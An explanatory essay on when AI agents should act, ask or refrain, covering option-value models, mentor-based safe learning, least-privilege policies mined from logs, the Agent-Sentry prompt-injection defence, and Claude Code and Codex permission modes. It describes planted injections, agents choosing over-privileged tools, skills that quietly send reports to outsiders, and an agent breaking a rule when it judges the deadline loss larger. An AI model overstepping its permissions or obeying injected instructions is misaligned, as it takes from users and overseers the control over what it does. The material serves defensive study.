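Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this kind of choice for land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. A planner can develop a piece of land now, develop it later or preserve it. Development is permanent, and its future benefits are uncertain until the second period begins. The planner could decide now what to do in both periods, using average future benefits, or could preserve the land now and make the second decision after learning what the benefits are. The difference is the quasi-option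 value:

E[max(preserve later, develop later)] − max(E[preserve later], E[develop later])

It can't be negative, because a planner who decides after seeing the facts can always do at least as well as one who decides beforehand. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the planner only compares average outcomes.

The office agent faces a small version of this problem. If it can wait for a reliable answer with no downside, its expected value is pB. If it commits now, its expected value is the larger of zero and pB − (1 − p)L. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two, which equals the smaller of pB and (1 − p)L. It comes to 0.5 minutes for the subfolder, 4.3 for the email and 0.4 for the deletion. The agent should spend no more than this on getting a reliable answer. Since a question takes 2 minutes, only the email is worth asking about, as before.

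Waiting has this value only if the agent learns something from it. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives over time whatever the planner does. This assumption often fails for permissions. If the agent leaves a duplicate file alone, asks nobody and watches no more sessions, it will know no more next month than it does today. Default-deny keeps open the option of deleting the file, but that option is worth nothing if nobody will ever reconsider.

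There isn't much evidence on how large quasi-option values are. OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which Bulte and colleagues found that the value of waiting justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But in a survey of 158 people about improving water quality in an Iowa lake, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. For the office agent, rough estimates of B and L may matter more than an exact value for waiting.

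### Small risks over many actions

With L = 2,000, the agent acts without asking only if the chance that the action is forbidden is below one in 1,000. An agent that takes 1,000 different actions, each with a one-in-1,000 risk, still has a 63% chance of taking at least one forbidden action.

If the losses simply add up, this doesn't change the threshold. Over 1,000 such actions, the agent expects to make one mistake, which loses 2,000 minutes, and it saves 2,000 minutes by not asking. The expected loss equals the time saved, just as it does for a single action.

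If a forbidden payment would bankrupt the office, L also includes the lost benefits of all the work the agent would have done afterwards, so L is larger the more work lies ahead. An office that wants at most a 1% chance of such a mistake over 1,000 actions can accept a risk of only about one in 100,000 per action. Few estimates of p are that precise. Uncertainty about the use probability alone was enough to move the estimate for deletion between 0.001 and 0.18.

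Asking doesn't remove the accumulated risk if the approver can err. Suppose the agent asks about 1,000 different actions like the supplier email, of which 570 are forbidden. An approver with an error rate of 0.2% will probably approve at least one of the forbidden ones.

### Learning from a mentor without trial and error

An agent can't learn by trying everything when some mistakes are irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether the agent can learn by asking instead, and whether it can ask less often over time.

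In their model, the agent meets a new situation at each step and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, any harm that nobody can repair. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is their product across all steps, so small risks accumulate as in the last example. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to both approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

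They assume that an answer remains useful in similar situations. If the mentor took an action in one situation, copying it in another adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two. Even with this assumption, in the worst case an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

The proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many small sections. The right action in one section gives no information about the right action in the next. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, because the risk has little room to build up within a narrow section. But Plaut and colleagues make the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions while keeping the risk per mistake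 high enough to make catastrophe nearly certain over T steps.

The problem becomes solvable if the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in a setting where no single mistake is disastrous. The agent keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step, it uses the weights to pick an action, then finds the most similar situation in which the mentor, when asked, took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor shows. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate.

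This procedure is a form of default-deny, because the agent takes only actions that the mentor has just shown or has shown in a similar situation. If the agent has never seen the mentor delete a file, it has to ask every time it is inclined to delete one. The measure of similarity determines what counts as the same action, so the procedure depends heavily on how well that measure fits the office's real rules.

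The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. A mentor who runs a one in 1,000 risk of catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one, and an agent that does equally well has no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

### Earning reward as well as avoiding disaster

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may still be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. If the agent can't ask for help, no learning method can guarantee a good outcome.

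Some earlier research avoids this difficulty by judging an agent only on how well it does from its current state. By that measure, an agent in Hell scores perfectly, because no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret grows with every step.

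They prove that the same procedure makes the average regret per step approach zero, even if some mistakes are permanent and the agent never sees the same situation twice. The share of steps on which the agent asks also approaches zero. The proof splits the regret into the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in the situations the agent reaches. A strong enough guarantee against catastrophe limits both.

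But the share of steps on which the agent asks falls very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the total number of questions over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). Leaving out constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and about 530,000 for n = 10. Describing an invoice, its supplier and its payment history could easily take more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n, and suggest that an initial set of recorded data could improve them considerably. The 30 office sessions could serve as that initial data.

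They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation, and nobody knows how to build a program that does that. The agent must also see everything relevant about its situation, and the mentor must always be available.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Another way to ask fewer questions is to work out which answers would change the plan. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, consider an agent that knows its goal but not all the side effects its user would accept. It divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it may not, and those whose status it doesn't know. It treats the unknown features as forbidden until the user says otherwise, so it follows default-deny and asks for exceptions.

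In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. The other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving one of two boxes. The robot needn't ask about a third box or another closed door, because no combination of answers would give it a reason to move that box or open that door. Their program finds the relevant features by assuming that everything unknown is allowed, planning the best route, then forbidding the changes that route makes and planning again.

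The robot may ask one question, about at most k features. For each possible question, the program finds the true answers for which that question does worst compared with the best alternative question. It then chooses the question with the smallest worst-case shortfall, called the maximum regret. Unlike the thresholds above, this method doesn't need p, so it is useful when the agent has no good estimate of p.

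If the program chooses a poor question, the robot may end up with a slower route than necessary, but not an unsafe one, because it changes only what the user has approved. This holds only if the user answers correctly, the robot knows exactly what its actions do, and it has at least one safe route before it asks. In the main version of the method, the robot infers nothing about other features from an answer about one.

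Zhang and colleagues tested the program on 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets. It always found a question with the smallest possible maximum regret, and it was much faster than checking every question. A simpler method, which added features to the question greedily, often did as well when k was small but fell behind as k grew. The program's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. All methods did well once the question could cover nearly every unknown feature. In tests where each carpet had a known probability of being allowed, asking rarely helped when that probability was very low, which matches the threshold c/B.

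A later paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drops the assumption that a safe route is already known. Every route to the switch now changes something the robot hasn't been told it may change. The robot has to ask about as few features as possible until it either finds a safe route or proves that there isn't one, in which case it leaves the switch on.

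### When refraining is also irreversible

Leaving the switch on may be harmless, but refraining can sometimes cause harm. If an invoice is due tonight and the agent has to email the supplier first, permission that arrives tomorrow will be too late to meet the deadline. The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy. Governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but they may also be unable to reverse the warming that happens while they wait for better information.

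The formulas need one more term. Let D be the loss if the agent doesn't act in time. To keep things simple, suppose that acting prevents this loss even if the action is forbidden, and that the manager again answers correctly and promptly. The expected values become:

- acting: pB − (1 − p)L
- asking: pB − (1 − p)D − c
- refraining: −D

If the agent can't ask, it should act rather than refrain when p > (L − D)/(L + B). If it can ask, it should ask rather than refrain when p > c/(B + D), and act rather than ask when p > 1 − c/(L − D), as long as L is larger than D.

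Suppose missing the deadline loses 500 minutes, about a day's work. For the supplier email, refraining is now worth −500, asking −283 and acting −1,136. Asking is still the best option, and it is now worthwhile at almost any p, because the threshold falls from 20% to 0.4%. With nobody to ask, the agent should send the email if it is at least 75% sure that it is allowed to, compared with 99.5% when there was no deadline.

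A deadline also makes an unreliable approver much more useful. With a deadline, asking about the email is better than refraining as long as the manager wrongly approves fewer than about 25% of forbidden emails, compared with 0.2% without one. The agent can accept a considerable risk of a wrong approval because missing the deadline is so harmful.

A slow answer is a bigger problem. If the manager has a 50% chance of replying before the deadline, and the agent refrains when she doesn't, it should send the email without asking once it is about 85% sure. If she replies promptly, it should ask unless it is at least 99.87% sure. How quickly someone answers an agent's questions may therefore explain much of the difference between cautious and bold agents.

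If D is larger than L, acting is better than refraining even when the agent is certain that the action is forbidden. This follows from treating a prohibition as just another loss to weigh. Some prohibitions work this way, and a clerk might reasonably break a rule about subfolders to save a contract. But an office that forbids payments without a second signature probably doesn't want its agent to make an exception whenever the agent calculates that a late fee would be worse, especially since the agent has to estimate both losses itself. The office can require a minimum p for certain actions, however large D is, and accept that it will sometimes miss a deadline. It can also have the agent ask on Monday about invoices due on Friday, so that there is still time to find another way to pay if the answer is no.

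## Turning recorded activity into least-privilege rules

An agent that weighs each action needs good estimates of probabilities and losses, and few offices would trust it to make them. Computer systems usually rely on something simpler, a list of what each user or program may do. Writing that list by hand is slow when a cloud platform offers thousands of operations, so administrators often generate it from a log of past activity. Such a log resembles a set of demonstrations, except that nobody has checked whether the recorded actions were permitted.

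### Two principles from 1975

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975), and two of them concern this list. Under fail-safe defaults, a system grants access only on the basis of an explicit permission, so it refuses any request that no entry covers. This is default-deny. Under least privilege, every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. (A privilege is permission to perform a certain operation on a certain resource, such as reading a file.)

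Fail-safe defaults determine what happens to requests that aren't on the list, while least privilege limits what goes on it. Suppose the office gives its agent a list with one entry, "any operation on any file", and refuses everything else. The agent can't send an email, because no entry mentions email, but it can delete the whole archive. The office has fully followed default-deny and still granted far more access than invoice processing needs.

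Real permission lists often grant more than is needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a security vendor's finding that the accounts it analysed on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs attached to software projects, had more privileges than they needed. The major cloud platforms refuse anything that no policy grants, so somebody had granted the unused cloud permissions.

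Saltzer and Schroeder defended fail-safe defaults partly by arguing that a forgotten permission soon leads to an error and a complaint, while a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed. False prohibitions and false permissions differ in a similar way.

However, this argument covers only what the administrator leaves off the list. An entry that is too broad is as hard to notice as a missing prohibition. Steen and Continella, who built a detector for misconfigured AWS policies, write that overly permissive policies are easy to introduce and often go undetected for a long time. advancedweb.hu's *What is the principle of least privilege*, a developer's blog post, adds that excessive permissions are harder to trace to whoever made the mistake than missing ones. An administrator who wants to avoid trouble therefore has a reason to grant too much.

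### Five steps from log to policy

Security researchers were using recordings to learn how programs normally behave well before cloud computing. In "A Sense of Self for Unix Processes" (1996), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues recorded the system calls of programs such as the mail program sendmail. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file. The researchers stored the short sequences of calls that occurred in normal use and treated any other sequence as a sign of trouble. A program could therefore look abnormal just by making familiar calls in an unfamiliar order.

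Niels Provos's Systrace (2003) turned recordings into rules that the operating system enforced. A training run produced a list of the system calls a program had made, with details such as file names. When the program later made an unlisted call, Systrace could prompt the user, or refuse the call if no user was available. Some programs generate a random name for each temporary file, so the recorded rule didn't match the file name in later runs, and somebody had to edit the policy by hand.

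Current methods are more elaborate but usually go through the same five steps:

1. Record activity over some observation period.
2. Group entries that differ only in ways that don't matter, such as the time of day.
3. Generalize each group into a rule that also covers similar requests missing from the log.
4. Try the policy without blocking anything, and count what it would have refused.
5. Enforce the policy, and repeat the process as work changes.

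Xu and Stoller (2014) point out in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* that a log gives only a lower bound on what people are entitled to do, so generalizing is necessary. They compare the task to learning from positive examples. The conservative learners described earlier are proven never to generalize too far, provided the rules have a known form. Programs that mine logs generally have no such proof, which makes the fourth step important. On Linux, for example, the security system SELinux has a "permissive" mode that logs each violation and lets the request through.

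Cloud providers now offer tools for several of these steps. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can read up to 90 days of recorded activity and draft a policy from the operations it finds. For some operations it leaves the resource blank, so the administrator has to decide how far the rule extends. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, an Amazon research paper, describes a method that starts from the customer's existing policy and finds changes that bring it closer to the logged use.

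### One logged operation at three levels

Suppose the log shows that a clerk read the file /invoices/harlow/march/2041.pdf. The folder holds 12 invoices, and the office's disk holds 60,000 files. An administrator could write the rule at three levels.

| Rule: the agent may read | Files covered today | Invoice 2042, in the same folder | Harlow's April invoices | Payroll files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
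| That exact path | 1 | No | No | No |
| Any file in harlow/march | 12 | Yes | No | No |
| Any file | 60,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The folder rule works until the first April invoice arrives, when the agent stops. Widening the rule to everything under /invoices lets the agent process April's invoices, but it also gives the agent access to every other supplier's invoices.

The folder rule can also start covering more files without anyone editing the rule. If a colleague saves a contract with bank details in harlow/march, the agent can read it. The administrator also has to decide how broadly to define the operation, as well as the file. Widening "read" to "any operation" would let the agent delete the 12 invoices.

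The office wants the agent to read invoices from the suppliers it handles, and none of these rules quite matches that. AWS's *SEC03-BP02 Grant least privilege access* recommends granting specific actions on specific resources under specific conditions, and setting permissions by attributes where possible. In its example, developers may manage only their own project's resources, so a developer who leaves the project loses access without anyone rewriting a rule. The office could likewise let the agent read any file labelled as an invoice from a supplier assigned to it. That rule would still work when the month changes, and it would keep payroll files off limits. It depends on accurate labels, though, because the agent could also read a payroll file mislabelled as one of those invoices.

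### Excess and missing privileges in a cloud log

Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, measured how well a program can choose the level by itself. They used 16 months of AWS logs from a software company, with 4.7 million entries from 38 users. The entries had 1,748 attributes. They dropped attributes whose values never repeated or never changed and grouped the values of others, for example by replacing each internet address with a US state or a country.

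Their program finds combinations of attributes that often occur together, such as a certain user, a certain service and a certain region, and treats each combination as a candidate rule. It scores the candidates as follows:

score = coverage + ω × (1 − excess)

Coverage is the share of the remaining log entries that the rule allows. Excess is the share of all possible requests that the rule would allow without support from those entries. The designer picks the weight ω. The program adds the best-scoring rule to the policy, removes the entries that rule covers, and repeats until no entries remain.

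Suppose a folder rule covers 60% of the entries with 1% excess, and an any-file rule covers 90% with 50% excess. If ω is 1, the folder rule wins by 1.59 to 1.40. If ω is 0.1, the any-file rule wins by 0.95 to about 0.70. A larger ω therefore makes for tighter rules. (The paper's discussion of its results has this the other way round, with a smaller ω giving tighter rules, so either the printed formula or the discussion seems to have the weight reversed.)

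The finished policy allows everything in the observation period, so the researchers tested it on the period that followed. They counted each request the policy would have refused as a missing privilege, and each possible request it would have allowed but nobody made as an excess privilege. They varied ω to plot one kind of error against the other and summarised each curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect policy.

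| Observation period | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.9963 |
| 15 days | 0.9985 |
| 30 days | 0.9993 |
| 45 days | 0.9991 |
| 60 days | 0.9987 |

A longer period generally meant fewer missing privileges but more excess ones, and 30 days gave the best balance. This may be partly because people change jobs, so old logs include work they no longer do. The differences are small, however.

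How the program generalized made a bigger difference than how much data it had. Sanders and Yue compared it with a simple method from their earlier paper, *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (2018), which grants the permissions used in the log. With 30 days of data, the new program allowed more of the needed requests than the simple method with 120 days. It also granted fewer unneeded permissions than the simple method with three days.

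These scores look almost perfect partly because common requests dominate the measure of missing privileges. In the last month of the log, an active user made 9,664 requests on average, so a policy that allowed 99% of them would still refuse about 97 per user. Users performed an average of 63 different operations that month, compared with 168 over the full 16 months. The two averages don't cover exactly the same users, but a month of logs evidently misses many of the operations a person will eventually perform.

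Excess rates are also hard to interpret. One of the reported settings produced a rate of 5%, which is about 25 million of the 510 million possible combinations of attributes. Many of these are probably trivial variations, such as the same user doing the same thing from another state.

Both measures treat the privileges people used as the ones they should have had. The company had an "allow all" policy, so the log contains no evidence of what anyone should have been refused. An excess privilege is not necessarily a false permission, because it may be a legitimate one that nobody needed that month. A missing privilege may likewise be one that the policy was right to withhold, rather than a false prohibition.

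### Estimating what the log has not seen

An administrator can estimate how often a new policy will refuse legitimate work before trying it out. The method goes back to Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. The estimated probability that the next action will be of a type the log doesn't contain is:

(number of types seen exactly once) / (total number of logged actions)

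If the office has logged 2,000 actions and 24 types of action appear only once, the estimated chance that a policy built from the log would block the next action is 24/2,000, or 1.2%. We can see this by removing each action in turn and checking whether a policy built from the other 1,999 would allow it. The policy would block only the 24 actions that were the only ones of their type.

If the policy refuses every type it hasn't seen, it will deny about 1.2% of legitimate actions. These denials add up over a long task. If the steps are independent, a 40-step task has a 0.988⁴⁰, or about 62%, chance of finishing without a denial. An agent that does 50 such tasks a day and asks about each denied step would ask roughly 24 questions a day. To get 95% of tasks through without a denial, the office would need to bring the rate down to about 0.13%, which means only two or three types could appear exactly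 once in 2,000 recorded actions.

Steps usually aren't independent. An unusual invoice may need several unfamiliar actions in a row, so denials cluster in a few tasks and more tasks have none. The average 40-step task contains 0.48 denied steps. If each affected task had three, 16% of tasks would be affected and the other 84% would have none.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

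| Level of the rules | Types seen once in 2,000 actions | Estimated denials | 40-step tasks with no denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact path | 1,400 | 70% | Almost none |
| Folder | 24 | 1.2% | 62% |
| Any file | 1 | 0.05% | 98% |

Looser rules always look better by this measure because it counts only denials. An administrator who chose a level by this measure alone would pick the any-file rule.

The method also assumes that future work resembles the logged work and that everything in the log was legitimate. A trial without blocking can test only the first assumption, by showing more denials than expected if the work has changed.

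### A bound learned from agents' own runs

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) applies learning from records to AI agents. The system aims to stop injections, which are instructions that an outsider has planted in material the agent reads. It records each run and uses these records to judge new actions.

The record includes both what the agent did and where each piece of information came from. If the office agent pays an invoice, for instance, the record shows whether it took the account number from the user's request, the office's supplier list or an incoming email. Linking every action to the sources of its inputs produces what the paper calls a provenance graph. The same payment can then look normal if the number came from the supplier list and suspicious if it came from an email, a difference that a plain list of approved account numbers would miss.

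The system checks each action in up to three stages. The first uses only the pattern in the graph to allow the action, block it or mark it as ambiguous. If the action is ambiguous, the second stage allows it when sensitive details, such as recipients and account numbers, are familiar from earlier legitimate runs and come from trusted sources. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the action with what the user asked for.

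Sequeira and Iqbal built the first stage in two versions. One is a trained classifier that estimates the probability that an action is malicious and treats the middle third of the range as ambiguous. The other is rule-based and uses combinations of eleven hand-written tests. A program selects the combinations by checking which occur in legitimate runs and which in attacks. The paper presents the system as blocking whatever falls outside the learned bound, but the rule-based version allows any action that matches none of the selected combinations. It therefore applies default-allow to actions that resemble nothing on record.

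Both versions learn from runs labelled as attacks as well as legitimate runs. A clerk who keeps to permitted actions can't supply examples of attacks. Only the second stage's list of familiar details comes purely from legitimate runs.

In the paper's main result, the rule-based version of the system allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs and blocked 94.3% of successful injections. The tests used two existing suites with seven agents, 126 legitimate runs and 544 attacks. The researchers fitted the rules to the same runs they tested them on, so no legitimate run was new to the system. They did this to match two rival systems whose policies also covered the whole test.

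| Version and test | Legitimate runs allowed | Injections blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, tested on the runs used to fit them | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Rules, tested on held-out runs | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Classifier, tested on held-out runs | 69.1% | 91.2% |

On new runs, the rules blocked nearly as many injections as before, but the share of legitimate runs they stopped rose from about 5% to 13%. The classifier did worse because it had little data to learn from. The shopping agent had only 11 legitimate runs, and the classifier allowed four of them.

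The classifier did better with more data. On a larger set with 3,299 legitimate runs, it allowed 96.4% of held-out legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of injections. However, many of the legitimate runs are rewordings of the same 757 tasks, so the training data may have included runs very similar to the held-out ones. When the classifier was trained on the larger set and tested on the original suites, it allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs, compared with 79.1% for the rules.

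Even 96.4% would be a problem for longer tasks. The system has to check about two actions per run in the larger set. If errors occurred independently at the same rate per action, only about 48% of legitimate tasks with 40 such actions would finish.

The language model accounts for some of the system's success. It alone, with a carefully tuned prompt, allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 95.4% of injections on the larger set, about as well as all three stages together. With an untuned prompt, those figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5%. Sequeira and Iqbal consider the model too fragile to be the main defence. With the classifier in the first stage, only 3.1% of decisions reached the model.

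### Privileges for one task at a time

A policy mined from months of activity grants the permissions for every task in the log all the time. If an office agent files invoices all year and sends letters to suppliers every December, its policy will also let it send those letters in June. Under least privilege, the agent would have that access only in December, or only while doing that task.

Conventional security policies did not have to account for permissions that change with the task, because most programs do one job. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has no fixed code to analyse and no developer who can list the permissions in advance. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a tool for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only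 to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right set of privileges changes. A system would have to predict each set securely from the request, even though the agent's memory already contains text from outside. Christodorescu and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

Several papers from 2026 test which privileges a task needs by taking some away. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. They count an action as excessive if the user's request doesn't authorise it, or if the agent can still complete the task without it. One real skill was supposed to chart someone's work sessions, but it also sent the report to an outside recipient. Of 68,312 published skills, 6,590 (nearly 10%) contained at least one excessive action.

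An action that is excessive for one task may be necessary for another. Wu and colleagues therefore change the skill so that the agent can reach an action only when the task calls for it, rather than deleting the action entirely. This cut the number of excessive actions in their tests by 88.56%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task they tried.

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for the project files that tell coding agents how to work. Its program lists the permissions a file requests, then runs the same task with and without one of them. It detected all 314 malicious files in the test and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones, or 3.5%. With so few harmless files, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

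Removing a permission and checking whether tasks still succeed gives better evidence of need than a log entry, because people use plenty of access they could do without. But the result holds only for the tasks tested. Removing one permission at a time can also mislead. If an agent can look up an order in either a database or a spreadsheet, it can still find the order after losing access to either one, so each permission looks unnecessary even though the agent needs one of them.

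In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that privileges that look harmless one by one can combine across several agents into far more authority than anyone meant to grant. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) name limiting aggregation and enforcing permissions at the moment an agent acts as the two main unsolved problems.

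### Habits and emergencies

A log records what people do, and some of it may be against the rules. If a clerk reads the payroll every month out of curiosity, a program that mines the log will find a regular pattern and write a rule that permits it, even though nobody had approved the access. Agents also use privileges they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of eleven language-model agents chose a tool with more privileges than they needed in over 30% of cases, when a more limited tool would have worked. In a log of their activity, the more powerful tools would look necessary.

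A log also leaves out things that people rarely need to do. Suppose an office has to restore its invoice archive from a backup about once every two years, at unpredictable times. A 90-day log has only about a 12% chance of including a restoration. A policy based on that log will therefore probably refuse the restoration, and the office will find out only when it needs to recover the archive.

Setting a minimum frequency doesn't solve both problems, because how often an action occurs doesn't show whether it was legitimate. A rule that ignores any action seen only once will exclude a single unauthorised look at the payroll, but it will also exclude a single legitimate restoration from backup. It will still allow an unauthorised look at the payroll that happens every month.

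Repeating the process can make the policy worse. Once the office enforces a policy, only the requests it permits can succeed. If a program rebuilds the policy each month from the last 30 days of successful requests, the permissions for the annual accounts will be gone by spring and still missing when staff need them next January. If the program also counts refused requests as evidence of need, anyone can widen the policy by repeating a forbidden request often enough, so somebody has to review the refusals and decide which were mistakes.

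Another way to find the permissions an ordinary program needs is to analyze its source code. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) does this for small cloud programs by finding every call to a cloud service and comparing the permissions those calls need with the ones the developers granted. This method can identify the permissions needed to restore a backup even if that code has never run. It doesn't work for an agent that decides what to do as it runs, because its next action isn't written down in advance.

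Hospitals use "break-glass" access for emergencies. A doctor who normally can't open a patient's record can do so by stating a reason, and the system alerts a reviewer, who later checks whether the reason was genuine. This suits reading a record or restoring an archive, where delay could do more harm than a wrong approval. It suits deletion badly, because the reviewer can't bring the file back. An office could give its agent emergency access to restore backups but still require a person's approval before it deletes anything.

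## How coding agents treat actions the user did not authorize

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that works on a software project by reading and editing files and running commands. Users often have to deal with actions that their permission lists don't cover. These lists rarely come from a log. The user writes a few rules by hand, adds more by answering prompts, and leaves everything else to the product's default settings.

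Slides from a course at UT Austin divide the design of such a system into what the agent can access and when it must ask for permission. A sandbox limits access to files and network connections, and the operating system enforces those limits whatever the agent tries. Permission rules determine when the agent must ask.

### Rules, and what happens without one

In Claude Code, a rule can allow an action, deny it, or make the agent ask first. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is narrower. If a user denies all commands for Amazon's cloud but allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code still refuses to run it. Codex offers the same three outcomes and applies the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*.

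In both products, a general prohibition overrides an explicit permission, unlike the strong permissions described earlier, which can act as exceptions. When two rules conflict, the more likely mistake is therefore to treat a permitted action as prohibited.

If no rule matches, the outcome in Claude Code depends mainly on the mode the user has chosen.

| Mode | What happens to an action that no rule covers |
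|---|---|
| Manual | Reads in the project run, and most edits, commands and network requests wait for the user |
| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands in the working directory also run |
| Auto | Reads and project edits run, and a second model reviews most other actions |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses whatever would have needed approval in manual mode |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything runs |

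Claude Code's "don't ask" mode is default-deny with an exception for reading, and its "bypass permissions" mode is almost default-allow. Manual mode adds the option of asking the user. If a script runs Claude Code in manual mode with nobody there to answer, the agent refuses any call that still needs approval, much as Systrace did in 2003.

The name "accept edits" can also mislead users about what they have permitted. The mode lets some file commands through without a prompt, including the one that deletes files. A user who thinks of it as permission to edit has also permitted deletion inside the working directory, so an invoice agent in this mode could remove the duplicate without asking.

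Codex's permissions depend mainly on where it is acting. Under the default settings in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it can read and edit files and run commands within the current workspace, but it must ask before editing files elsewhere or using the network. OpenAI recommends this arrangement for folders under version control and read-only access for other folders. Codex also can't write to the folder that holds the version history. This fits the earlier calculation, because a bad edit does little harm if somebody can restore the previous version. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") recommends the same "Ask for approval" mode for most tasks.

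Codex used to have a stricter policy, called "untrusted", for projects the user had not declared safe. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that it prompted for every command that changed anything, even if the sandbox already limited what the command could do. OpenAI retired the policy in August 2026. Crosley, in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, quotes the replacement policy, under which Codex asks before every command in a project marked as untrusted unless a rule explicitly allows the command. The default for an unlisted command therefore depends on both what the command does and how much the user trusts the project.

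### One mode with several defaults

Anthropic launched Claude Code's auto mode on 24 March 2026 (Willison 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), and new interactive sessions now normally start in it. The user's own rules still apply first, with some exceptions. Claude Code then applies default-allow to most reads and to edits inside the project. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits are allowed because people can review them afterwards through version control.

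Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a second model that approves or blocks the action in the user's place. Anthropic's stated principle for these actions is close to default-deny. Anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized unless the user's messages authorize it. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction to fix it.

The principle has exceptions in both directions. The agent may install software packages the project already lists, even if the user didn't mention them, and may delete jobs it started earlier in the same session. But it may not irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session, deploy to a live system or change who has access to a project, unless the user clearly asked for that.

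For the invoice agent, these defaults would probably give much the same results as weighing benefits and losses did. The classifier would allow the agent to create a subfolder inside the project. The email would send the office's figures to an outsider, so the classifier would check for a message from the user authorizing it. Deleting the duplicate would need a specific request, because the file existed before the agent started. The classifier doesn't have to estimate probabilities here, because Anthropic has already sorted kinds of action by how much harm they can do and how easily they can be undone.

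Claude Code also interprets prohibitions more broadly than permissions when a user states them in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent shouldn't send its changes to the shared server, the classifier blocks every matching action until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent decides that the reason for it has passed. A force-push overwrites the shared history of a branch, which is a separate line of work on a project. To permit one, the user has to name the branch, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. The permission then covers only that one action, unless the user makes clear that it is a standing one.

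Anthropic warns that the classifier rereads prohibitions from the conversation each time, so one can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. A deny rule is more reliable.

Some of these defaults have already changed. In March, under the list that Willison published, the classifier was supposed to block pushes straight to a project's main branch, since these skip the usual review. According to the current documentation, it allows them by default. An agent is now allowed to push to the main branch even if its user has never mentioned it and the user's wishes may not have changed. This is a good reason to treat such a default as a policy rather than a belief about what the user permits.

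### The request to clean up old branches

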